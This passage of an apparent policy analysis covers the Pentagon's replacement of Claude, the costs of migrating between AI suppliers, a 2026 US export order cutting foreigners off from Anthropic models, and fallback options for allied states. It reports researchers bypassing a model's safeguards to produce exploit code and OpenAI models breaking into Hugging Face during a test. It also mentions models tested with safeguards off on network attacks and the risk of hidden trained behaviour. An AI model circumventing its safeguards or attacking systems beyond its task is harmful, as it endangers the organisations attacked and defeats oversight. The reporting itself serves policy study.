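An auditor can estimate the shared fraction by listing the plausible ways to lose the main supplier, judging how likely each is, and checking which would also stop the backup. If those account for 40% of the total likelihood, the shared fraction is 40%. The estimate will be rough, but the exercise usually also shows which links to duplicate, which is more useful.

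### When every supplier accepts the same terms

Two suppliers with the same contract terms can still have fully independent systems. If OpenAI's service fails, Grok can take over, even though both companies let the Pentagon use their models for anything lawful. All eight agreements of May 2026 are for "lawful operational use", so the Pentagon's approach is sound protection against a supplier failing or withdrawing.

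The same approach weakens any developer that wants to restrict how the Pentagon uses its model. While Claude was the only model on the classified networks, an official who disliked Anthropic's bans had to negotiate or do without the model. Now the official can give the work to a company without those bans. In the earlier bargaining example, the state lost $40 million by walking away from a sole developer, but only $5 million once it had a second source running. A developer that asks for a new restriction therefore risks its own revenue, while the state would lose little by switching.

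Adding more suppliers on these terms does not restore the pressure, and competition for work may weaken it further. The Pentagon has already asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses, and a developer whose model refuses more than its rivals' can expect to lose work to them. The effect would reverse if all the suppliers insisted on the same ban, because even with eight suppliers the Pentagon would have none that allowed the banned use.

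Some pressure can come from outside the military market. When OpenAI amended its February agreement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", O'Brien and Toropin reported. That week, more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude. Public opinion probably had more to do with the amendment than any need the Pentagon had for OpenAI's goodwill. It may not help with the next contract if the public isn't paying attention.

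## Moving off a supplier already in use

An office that already uses a second supplier for live work can leave its main supplier within days. Most offices have to find, test and install a replacement while they still rely on the old model. The Pentagon was in that position on 27 February 2026, when Trump and Hegseth ordered Claude removed after Anthropic refused to drop its two bans. In March the armed forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran, mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

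A planned departure has eight steps, and several of them can run at the same time.

| Step | What tends to go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Find every use | A contractor's product contains the model and nobody listed it | A tool stops working when the old model goes off |
| Rank the uses | Officials move the easy ones and put off the rest | Important work is still waiting near the deadline |
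| Test the replacement on the same tasks | A good average hides a new kind of mistake | A case-by-case comparison finds one type of task getting worse |
| Rewrite prompts and tools | Old instructions still run but give poorer answers | Staff correct more, or go back to spreadsheets |
| Obtain accreditation | Approval takes longer than planned, or covers another version | Finished software sits unused |
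| Run both models | Staff look only for the old model's mistakes | Other offices find the errors first |
| Switch | The new service lacks capacity, or there is no way back | Answers slow down at busy hours |
| Confirm removal | A forgotten program still calls the old model | The network logs blocked connections |

### Finding and ranking the uses

US civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which help with the search but can miss some uses. About half of 20 agencies' inventories for 2025 mentioned Claude or Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, but that is almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although roughly 100 of its engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude in its cybersecurity centre through an Andesite AI product, which accessed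 the model through Amazon's Bedrock service. The department had disclosed this, but an official who searched only for contracts with Anthropic would have missed it.

Contractors also have trouble finding out where their own suppliers use a model. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies subcontract to one another so often that a program's users may not know it relies on Claude. The cloud host's logs are probably the best place to look, because they record which model answered each request. An official can then trace each account with many requests to the program that sent them.

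The order in which a government should move its uses off a supplier depends on why it is leaving. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Starting there makes sense if the model itself is dangerous, as the Pentagon said it was in March.

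A government that leaves a supplier over price or contract terms should begin with a few unimportant tasks, so that its first mistakes do little harm. It can then move the important ones while there is still time to fix problems. If Claude was no riskier than its rivals, as the government later conceded, starting the move with nuclear systems did little for security and risked a hurried replacement there.

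### Testing the replacement and rewriting what surrounds it

Testers should give the replacement the tasks that the old model has been doing and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the old model was right on 460 of 500 past tasks and the new one is right on 465. The new model may have corrected 30 of the old model's 40 mistakes and made 25 new ones. If 15 of those 25 involve the names of Iranian ships, the analysts who follow shipping have a worse tool than before, even though the overall score went up. Experienced users should mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, because many will have a favourite.

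Prompts may need rewriting too. If an office told Claude to be brief because its answers ran long, the same instruction could make a terser model leave out something important. Software that calls the model can also fail outright. For example, an agent's program may require search requests in a particular format and reject those that another model formats differently.

Agents are harder to move than chatbots because errors add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). At 97% per step, it completes the task only about 54% of the time. Someone asking a chatbot single questions might hardly notice the difference between those two models.

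Both kinds of use existed at the Pentagon. Maven relied on prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One source expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven's software. Other developers stood to lose agents they had made to search huge amounts of data.

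Most military uses were probably easier to move than these. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon adviser Lauren Kahn described Claude's role on the classified networks as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

### Approval, overlap and proof of removal

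A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models", but security approval takes far longer. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Officials should therefore apply for accreditation at the start, while the testers are still working. Applying for two candidate models is worthwhile if staff can manage the paperwork, since an approval is useless if the model then fails the tests.

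Running both models for a while lets staff learn what mistakes the new one makes. Kahn studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, and she worries that it will be somewhat worse in the early stages of a switch. Users know from months of practice which of Claude's answers need checking, and they may keep looking for those faults while the replacement makes different ones. People who have built the most elaborate workflows around the old model have the most to relearn.

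An office can show analysts the cases in which the two models disagree, but reviewing them takes a lot of work in a war. In March, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day. If two models disagreed on 8% of them, analysts would have about 80 extra cases to settle every day, and they would still miss any mistake that both models made.

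Offices should switch one at a time. Before each one does, someone should write down what would make it return to the old model, such as a certain number of serious errors in a week, because people who have announced a success are slow to reverse it. The old model should stay available until the new one has handled at least one very busy period.

It is hard to prove that the old model is gone. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. For instance, their software might contain open-source code that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic's authorship alone doesn't enable the code to contact Anthropic, so a department has to decide whether vendors must remove such code before it asks them to certify anything. The same question arises for software that an engineer wrote with Claude's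 help.

When the developer runs the service, blocking the connection is a better test of whether use has stopped than a signed certificate. The leaders of the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to stop all the department's users from reaching Anthropic's tools. Technicians can check the firewall's logs after such a block, since each blocked attempt points to a use that the inventory missed. On a classified network with its own copy of the model, the host can switch that copy off for a day to see which users report problems, then delete it.

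### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Davies's order in early March gave the Pentagon 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by the 180-day deadline that they no longer used the products on defence contracts. Only Davies could grant an exemption. Applicants had to show that the work was critical to a mission and had no viable alternative, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests", but the Pentagon has not published how many it received or granted.

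On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department had ordered the removal of the products and then begun looking for a replacement.

Two days later, a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times described unhappy users. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's former jobs, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. A contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before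 the deadline.

Most of these people spoke anonymously, and several plainly preferred Claude. They spoke less than three weeks after the formal designation, before most of them could have used a finished replacement. Their accounts are good evidence that the move began badly, but they don't cover how it ended.

The California court issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 2 April, Davies sent out a second memorandum, which Breaking Defense obtained. It was almost word for word the same as the first, but it left out the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk and started a new 180-day period. That period ended on 29 September, four weeks after the original deadline. The memorandum's timing, a week after the injunction, suggests that the deadline was changed for legal rather than technical reasons.

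The order moved slowly through the department. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a notice on 9 July, 98 days into the 180-day period. The notice gave them until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that learned of the order from this notice had about three weeks to find the products and another month to remove them. The laboratory wanted the last four weeks for paperwork and contract changes.

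Michael's figure of "about 90%" dates from 10 September, when he told Vincent and other reporters that Maven had moved months before and that the rest of the classified work would follow by the end of the month. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" and that operations were unaffected (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He listed the models now in use as those of xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron.

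If both men are right, the main classified systems switched over in about seven months, much faster than Saunders had predicted. One likely reason is that Maven and the networks it runs on were already approved, so officials had to assess only the new models. The department may also have hurried the reviews.

Sankar had as much interest in a success as Michael did, because Palantir sells Maven and would not want customers to think Maven had suffered. Michael also did not explain what he was counting. If five of a department's 50 systems handle 90% of the questions, changing those five moves 90% of the work but leaves 45 systems to change. Those 45 would include many of the small, odd programs that are hardest to find.

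Michael's figure covers only classified work, whereas Davies's order covered all the department's systems and its contractors' defence work. In October, Toh and Mullins had only old reports to support their doubts, but the Pentagon hasn't released anything that would prove them wrong.

Even if the Pentagon replaced Claude on Maven, it could still have been using another Anthropic model elsewhere. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April.

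### Why civilian agencies were quicker

Many civilian agencies shut Claude off within a week of the President's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the first day and lost little, because it was still trying Claude out in a test environment. The Treasury's spokesman told FedScoop that the department's engineers had moved "easily" to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and were trying Grok. Programmers can change tools quickly because their existing code doesn't need the old model, and they find many of a new model's mistakes when they run the code it writes.

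The State Department was the best prepared because its chatbot, StateChat, which serves thousands of staff, could already work with more than one model. Within days the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). Staff who had built their own versions of the chatbot on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to switch models.

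The quick switch left StateChat with a model trained on older data. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, while the Claude version's ran to June 2025. A diplomat who asked about a late-2024 election could have got a confident answer from a model with no training data on it, unless StateChat supplied a recent document with the question. An agency that has to switch in a week takes whichever model is ready, which may be an old one.

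At some other agencies, replacing Claude involved more than shutting it off. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude and pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. But the department told its divisions only to plan for replacing the applications that used Claude, and to wait for guidance before changing anything. NASA had one chatbot that used Claude and was planning another, and FedScoop could not establish whether either had an alternative model. NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline.

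Civilian agencies switched faster mainly because they had less to move. They used Claude for drafting, summaries and code, usually on unclassified networks where rival products were already available. A personnel office would be inconvenienced by a few days without a chatbot, but an intelligence unit in a war may be unable to pause its work for an afternoon.

At least one civilian agency also reversed its removal of Anthropic's models. After the injunction, GSA announced that it was restoring them to its own chatbot, its services for other agencies and its purchasing schedule. An agency that had deleted its Claude prompts in March would have had to write them again. Storing old prompts, settings and test results costs almost nothing, so a government leaving a supplier should keep them, particularly while a court could still reverse the order to leave.

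### What is known about performance afterwards

Officials have described the results only in general terms. Michael, for example, said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT, and Sankar said that operations had not suffered. Neither gave an error rate, a response time or a score on a shared set of tasks.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If that is accurate, it shows the difference AI makes, but not how ChatGPT compares with Claude, because the military was already using Claude for this sort of work before the switch.

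The users' preference is also hard to interpret. They compared new versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude that was probably months older, and developers had improved all their models in the meantime. ChatGPT may have seemed better because it was newer. The Pentagon would have needed to test the latest Claude to find out whether changing supplier had helped or hurt.

To learn whether changing models made its work better or worse, an office can run a few hundred real tasks through its copy of the old model before switching it off, and save the answers. Testers can then give the same tasks to every later model and have experts compare the results. If nobody at the Pentagon did this for Maven before the old copy was switched off, the department has lost the simplest way to check Michael's claim.

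### What a departure costs

GSA had arranged for agencies to buy Claude for $1 a year each, but an agency that took the offer could still have spent thousands of staff hours building on it.

Suppose an office has 200 workflows. Retesting each one with the new model takes 40 staff hours, or 8,000 hours in all. Thirty of the workflows also need 200 hours of rewriting each, which adds 6,000 hours and brings the total to 14,000.

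| Situation | Retesting | Rewriting | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 8,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| 60 workflows need rewriting, not 30 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| 40 forgotten workflows turn up, six of which need rewriting | 9,600 | 7,200 | 16,800 |
| The 100 least important workflows get 10 hours of retesting each | 5,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |

One person works about 800 hours in six months, so the office needs 18 people to finish the planned work within a deadline like the Pentagon's, or 25 if twice as many workflows need rewriting. These people must know the work well enough to judge the answers, and they are usually the ones the office can least spare.

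The office also pays two suppliers during the overlap. Suppose staff time costs $100 an hour and the old model costs $400,000 a month. The planned 14,000 hours cost $1.4 million and a four-month overlap costs $1.6 million, for a total of $3 million. If accreditation takes 12 months, as Saunders thought it might, the overlap costs $4.8 million and the total rises to $6.2 million. In that case the office would save more by speeding up the approval than by rewriting its prompts more cheaply.

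The cost of leaving also affects the next negotiation. If it is $3 million, the present supplier can charge almost $1 million a year more than an equally good rival over a three-year contract, and the office still wouldn't save money by switching. For the same reason, a slightly better rival model rarely justifies moving everything. The office would do better to move the 10 or 20 workflows that would gain the most and leave the others until they need work anyway.

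Retesting takes up more than half of the planned hours, and an office can do much of that work in advance. If staff already had a set of past tasks with agreed answers for each workflow, retesting might take 15 hours per workflow instead of 40. That would save 5,000 hours on this move, and another 5,000 on the next if staff kept the sets up to date.

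## Securing access when the supplier answers to another government

The Pentagon chose to leave Anthropic and took about seven months to do it. Anthropic's foreign customers had no warning in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the company's two newest models. A government that buys from a foreign developer can suddenly lose access to a model, even with a good contract and an excellent relationship with the supplier, because the developer has to obey its own government.

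### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that use it for cyber defence. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests resembling hacking. At 5:21 pm in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut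 both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through published rules, but such a letter lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The department had never used one to cut off all foreigners worldwide.

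Lutnick wrote, without giving details, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The government had learned of a report in which Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, found several software flaws and, in one case, had the model write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called this a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

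Anthropic called the bypass narrow and says that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same code when given the same task (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some of the officials involved also came to think the document behind the alarm was misleading, according to a New York Times report cited by the law professor Théodore Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at hacking, so officials had reason to worry about a bypass, but this one seems to have given foreigners nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

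On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so customers got back a slightly less useful model.

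### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Sending a copy of a model's weights abroad is plainly an export. But when a user in Paris asks Claude a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text reaches Paris. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

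For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule. The law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Claude's users receive no such release, because they never see its weights, design or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on Claude's answers. The essay answers that the rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

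Commerce's best argument is that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for building a cyber weapon might count (Rozenshtein, 2026, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). This argument would cover a few dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order also stopped a Canadian from asking Fable 5 to summarise a contract. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could justify such a broad ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

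Four members of the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the statute's required public notice procedure (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The order probably exceeded the department's powers, at least for ordinary uses of Fable 5. This offers a foreign government little reassurance, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and negotiated instead of suing, and the ban ended a week after Legion sued.

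### What allied users lost

The fullest study of the problem for states without a leading developer is *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey. They say that businesses which had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Some surely did, but Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few can have built much on it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept working, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For 19 days, most users had the second-newest model instead of the newest. The order would have done far more damage if it had come a year after launch or covered all of the developer's models.

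Allied cyber defenders had more to lose, because Mythos 5 could find holes in banks' and hospitals' software before attackers did. They also waited longest to regain access. The organisations that regained the model on 26 June were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the US government about access for its international partners, although the legal ban had just ended.

A second American supplier would have helped only in part. OpenAI's existing models were unaffected, but on 26 June it released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners approved by the US government (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). For a short time, a foreign government could not get the newest model from either company.

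French politicians from Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left to Jordan Bardella on the right treated the order as proof that Europe depends too heavily on the United States. Christakis rejects the claim that it was a "kill switch" against Europe. He argues that Washington wanted the models off for everybody, and that the order applied to foreigners because export law offered the only quick way to act. His account fits the first two weeks well, when Americans lost the models too, but it fits the third week less well, when selected American organisations had Mythos 5 back and allied ones did not.

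The right remedy depends on Washington's motive. If it overlooked its allies, they can ask for an exemption next time. If it meant to pressure them, a promise of access would give them little security.

### The precedent at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague had already experienced a deliberate cut-off. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the court over its investigations of Americans and Israelis, and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended services to the court as a whole and had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to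 the sanctioned official's disconnection. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

Proton's email works much like Microsoft's, so Khan could replace what he had lost. A government that loses access to the best AI model may not find another as good. But switching models involves moving less data than switching office suites, because a model holds almost none of its users' records, while an office suite holds years of documents and calendars.

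The loss of Khan's email also didn't affect Microsoft's American customers, because the company could single out one account. Anthropic could not single out foreigners in June, so its American customers suffered too, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly asked the government to relent. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. Once a developer can sort its users this way, Washington can cut off foreigners without affecting Americans, so domestic pressure to relent may be weaker next time.

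### Five remedies compared

The costs below follow Woodward and Rogoyski where they give figures. The times are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Cost | Time needed | Protects against | Leaves exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee from the producing state | Concessions in other negotiations | Months to years | A hasty order that overlooks allies | A deliberate cut-off |
| Closed model hosted at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus the developer's fee | About a year | A sudden switch-off | Loss of later versions |
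| Open-weight model hosted at home | The same machines; the weights are usually free | Weeks, if the machines are ready | Withdrawal of any closed model | An end to new open releases |
| Regional pool | Billions of dollars, shared | Several years | Costs too high for one state | Chip controls and quarrels between members |
| National frontier model | Billions of dollars, again for each generation | Several years | Loss of all foreign models | Chip controls |

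### A promise of access

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate assurances like those that exist for energy and defence supplies. The producing state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies before restricting one, exempt some of their users and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement.

The exemption is the most useful of these, and it can be simple. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick attached a list of organisations and wrote that they and their foreign employees no longer needed a licence. An allied government could ask for a standing list that includes its cyber agencies, power grids and hospitals, so that officials would not have to draw one up in a hurry. Good relations alone do not guarantee access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the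 US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but British users still lost the model with everyone else.

A state that signs an agreement to guarantee its access gives up some of its freedom to use the other remedies, particularly Chinese models. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a framework for a vast data centre.

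Allies may also doubt that Washington would keep its word. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European countries, its allies for decades, still paid for their own system, Galileo. Losing GPS would have done enough damage to justify the expense even if a denial was unlikely. A guarantee therefore works best alongside a fallback, which also strengthens the state's bargaining position.

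### A closed model on home soil

A foreign government could ask a developer to install its closed model in a data centre in that government's country, much as Anthropic does for the Pentagon with Claude Gov. The developer could not then switch off the installed copy, which would keep working even under a ban on new exports.

However, the arrangement gives Washington firmer legal grounds to control the next version, because nobody seriously disputes that sending weights to another country is an export. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove the entry until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. No standing rule now requires a licence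 for such weights, but Commerce could impose that requirement on a single company by sending it another letter. Developers may also refuse to send weights, since a thief who copied the file would have the whole model.

Computing hardware creates another dependence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that countries which build data centres to escape American clouds mostly come to depend on another layer of American technology instead. About 70% of the projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

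The November rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States. Brazil's government would therefore need American permission to equip its own data centre with these chips, while an American cloud company might equip one nearby without a licence.

Depending on a foreign developer's online service is more dangerous than depending on foreign chips. An order against the service can stop work the same evening, while an order against chip sales leaves the installed chips running and hurts gradually, as they wear out or demand grows. Counting a state's foreign partners does not capture this difference. A state that moves from an American service to American chips in its own building gains perhaps several years to respond.

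By a rough check, the Surrey estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars is reasonable for a government's important work. At the Surrey figure of $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 chips to run it, so one installation would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A budget of $50 million would buy between 15 and 26 installations, before staff, electricity and security, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip.

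The government needs only enough machines for its vital requests, not for all its usual traffic. If fully replacing a foreign service would take 20 installations, and the register of uses shows that 15% of requests are vital, three installations would handle those for under $10 million. Officials should then practise moving the vital work to them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model on those machines will keep working whatever happens to Anthropic or OpenAI. Its usefulness as a fallback depends on how far it trails the best closed models, a gap that several groups now measure.

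The British institute AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code in web browsers such as Chrome. The leading closed models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

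The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to see the models' full ability. With the safeguards on, as they are for ordinary customers, the models would have refused much of this work, including some that a defender needs. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A weaker model can therefore be more useful for cyber defence than a stronger one that refuses the work.

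Other studies measure the gap in time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese open-weight model to closed models of similar ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber skill from the research group Epoch AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the days that open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. The British institute's most recent result is in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026).

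| Source | Open-weight model | What it compared | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July estimate | Leading open models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall scores | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | Overall scores | 177 days |
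| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated network attacks | About 5 months |

The results differ partly because they come from different tests and models. Together they suggest a gap of three to seven months, and most of the longer estimates are for cyber work. AISI estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed since then, though AISI thinks it has stayed about the same since July.

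AISI found in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. So five months after Washington barred foreigners from Mythos 5 in June, anyone with enough chips could download and run a model with similar skill at attacking networks. An allied defender who lost access to Mythos 5 for those few weeks would now have a fair substitute for it, but not for the closed models released since.

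The gap between a stored model and the frontier grows once a government stops receiving new models. If a government has stored an open-weight model that is four months behind the frontier and then loses access to all new models, closed or open, its fallback will be 16 months behind a year later. Stored weights therefore protect well against a dispute that lasts weeks or months, but poorly against one that lasts years.

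### Exchanging an American dependence for a Chinese one

Most of the strongest models in the table are Chinese. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, published by CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the June ban pushed European and Asian customers towards them. Beijing can't recall a model file that a foreign government has already copied, so officials who choose a Chinese model should insist on a copy of the file and avoid online services in China.

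A state that relies entirely on free Chinese releases would depend on China instead of the United States for future models. Moonshot or Z.ai could stop publishing weights for business reasons, or the Chinese government could tell them to stop, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

A Chinese developer could also have trained hidden behaviour into its model, and testing can't rule that out for any developer's model. A government can limit the harm by running the model on a network with no outside connection, so that it can't send secrets out. Isolating the model doesn't protect against deliberately bad answers. Officials might therefore let a Chinese model translate and summarise, where a second model can check its work, but not write the software for a power station.

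Washington may also object to the use of Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July that the United States was considering limits on access to them. On 22 July an association of small technology companies asked the government to distinguish between models operated by a foreign adversary and published weights that an American company runs itself. Two days later Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite. If Washington restricted Chinese open-weight models, allied states that rent them through American clouds could lose them on the same day as closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski sensibly advise states to store the weights themselves and have enough machines to run them.

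A state can avoid Chinese models by accepting an older fallback. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most offices would hardly notice the difference when translating or summarizing. Ergo is American, but nobody can switch off a stored copy, so it is probably the better first choice for most allied governments. They could keep a Chinese model in reserve for work that needs the extra ability.

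### Sharing machines with neighbours

Small states that build a data centre together share the cost of the building, the engineers and the testers, and can negotiate with suppliers as one large customer.

Countries that share spare capacity save less than they might expect. Suppose five countries would each need 200 chips to keep vital work going without American models. If they lost access at different times, a shared reserve of 400 chips might be enough. But an American order cutting off all foreigners would hit the five on the same day, and they would need 1,000 chips. The members should agree in advance whose work comes first, since they won't want to negotiate it during a crisis.

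The European Union has the largest such plan. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion. In mid-2026 the programme planned four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. A cluster of that size costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so five would cost $15 billion to $25 billion. The chips still have to come from abroad, and European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

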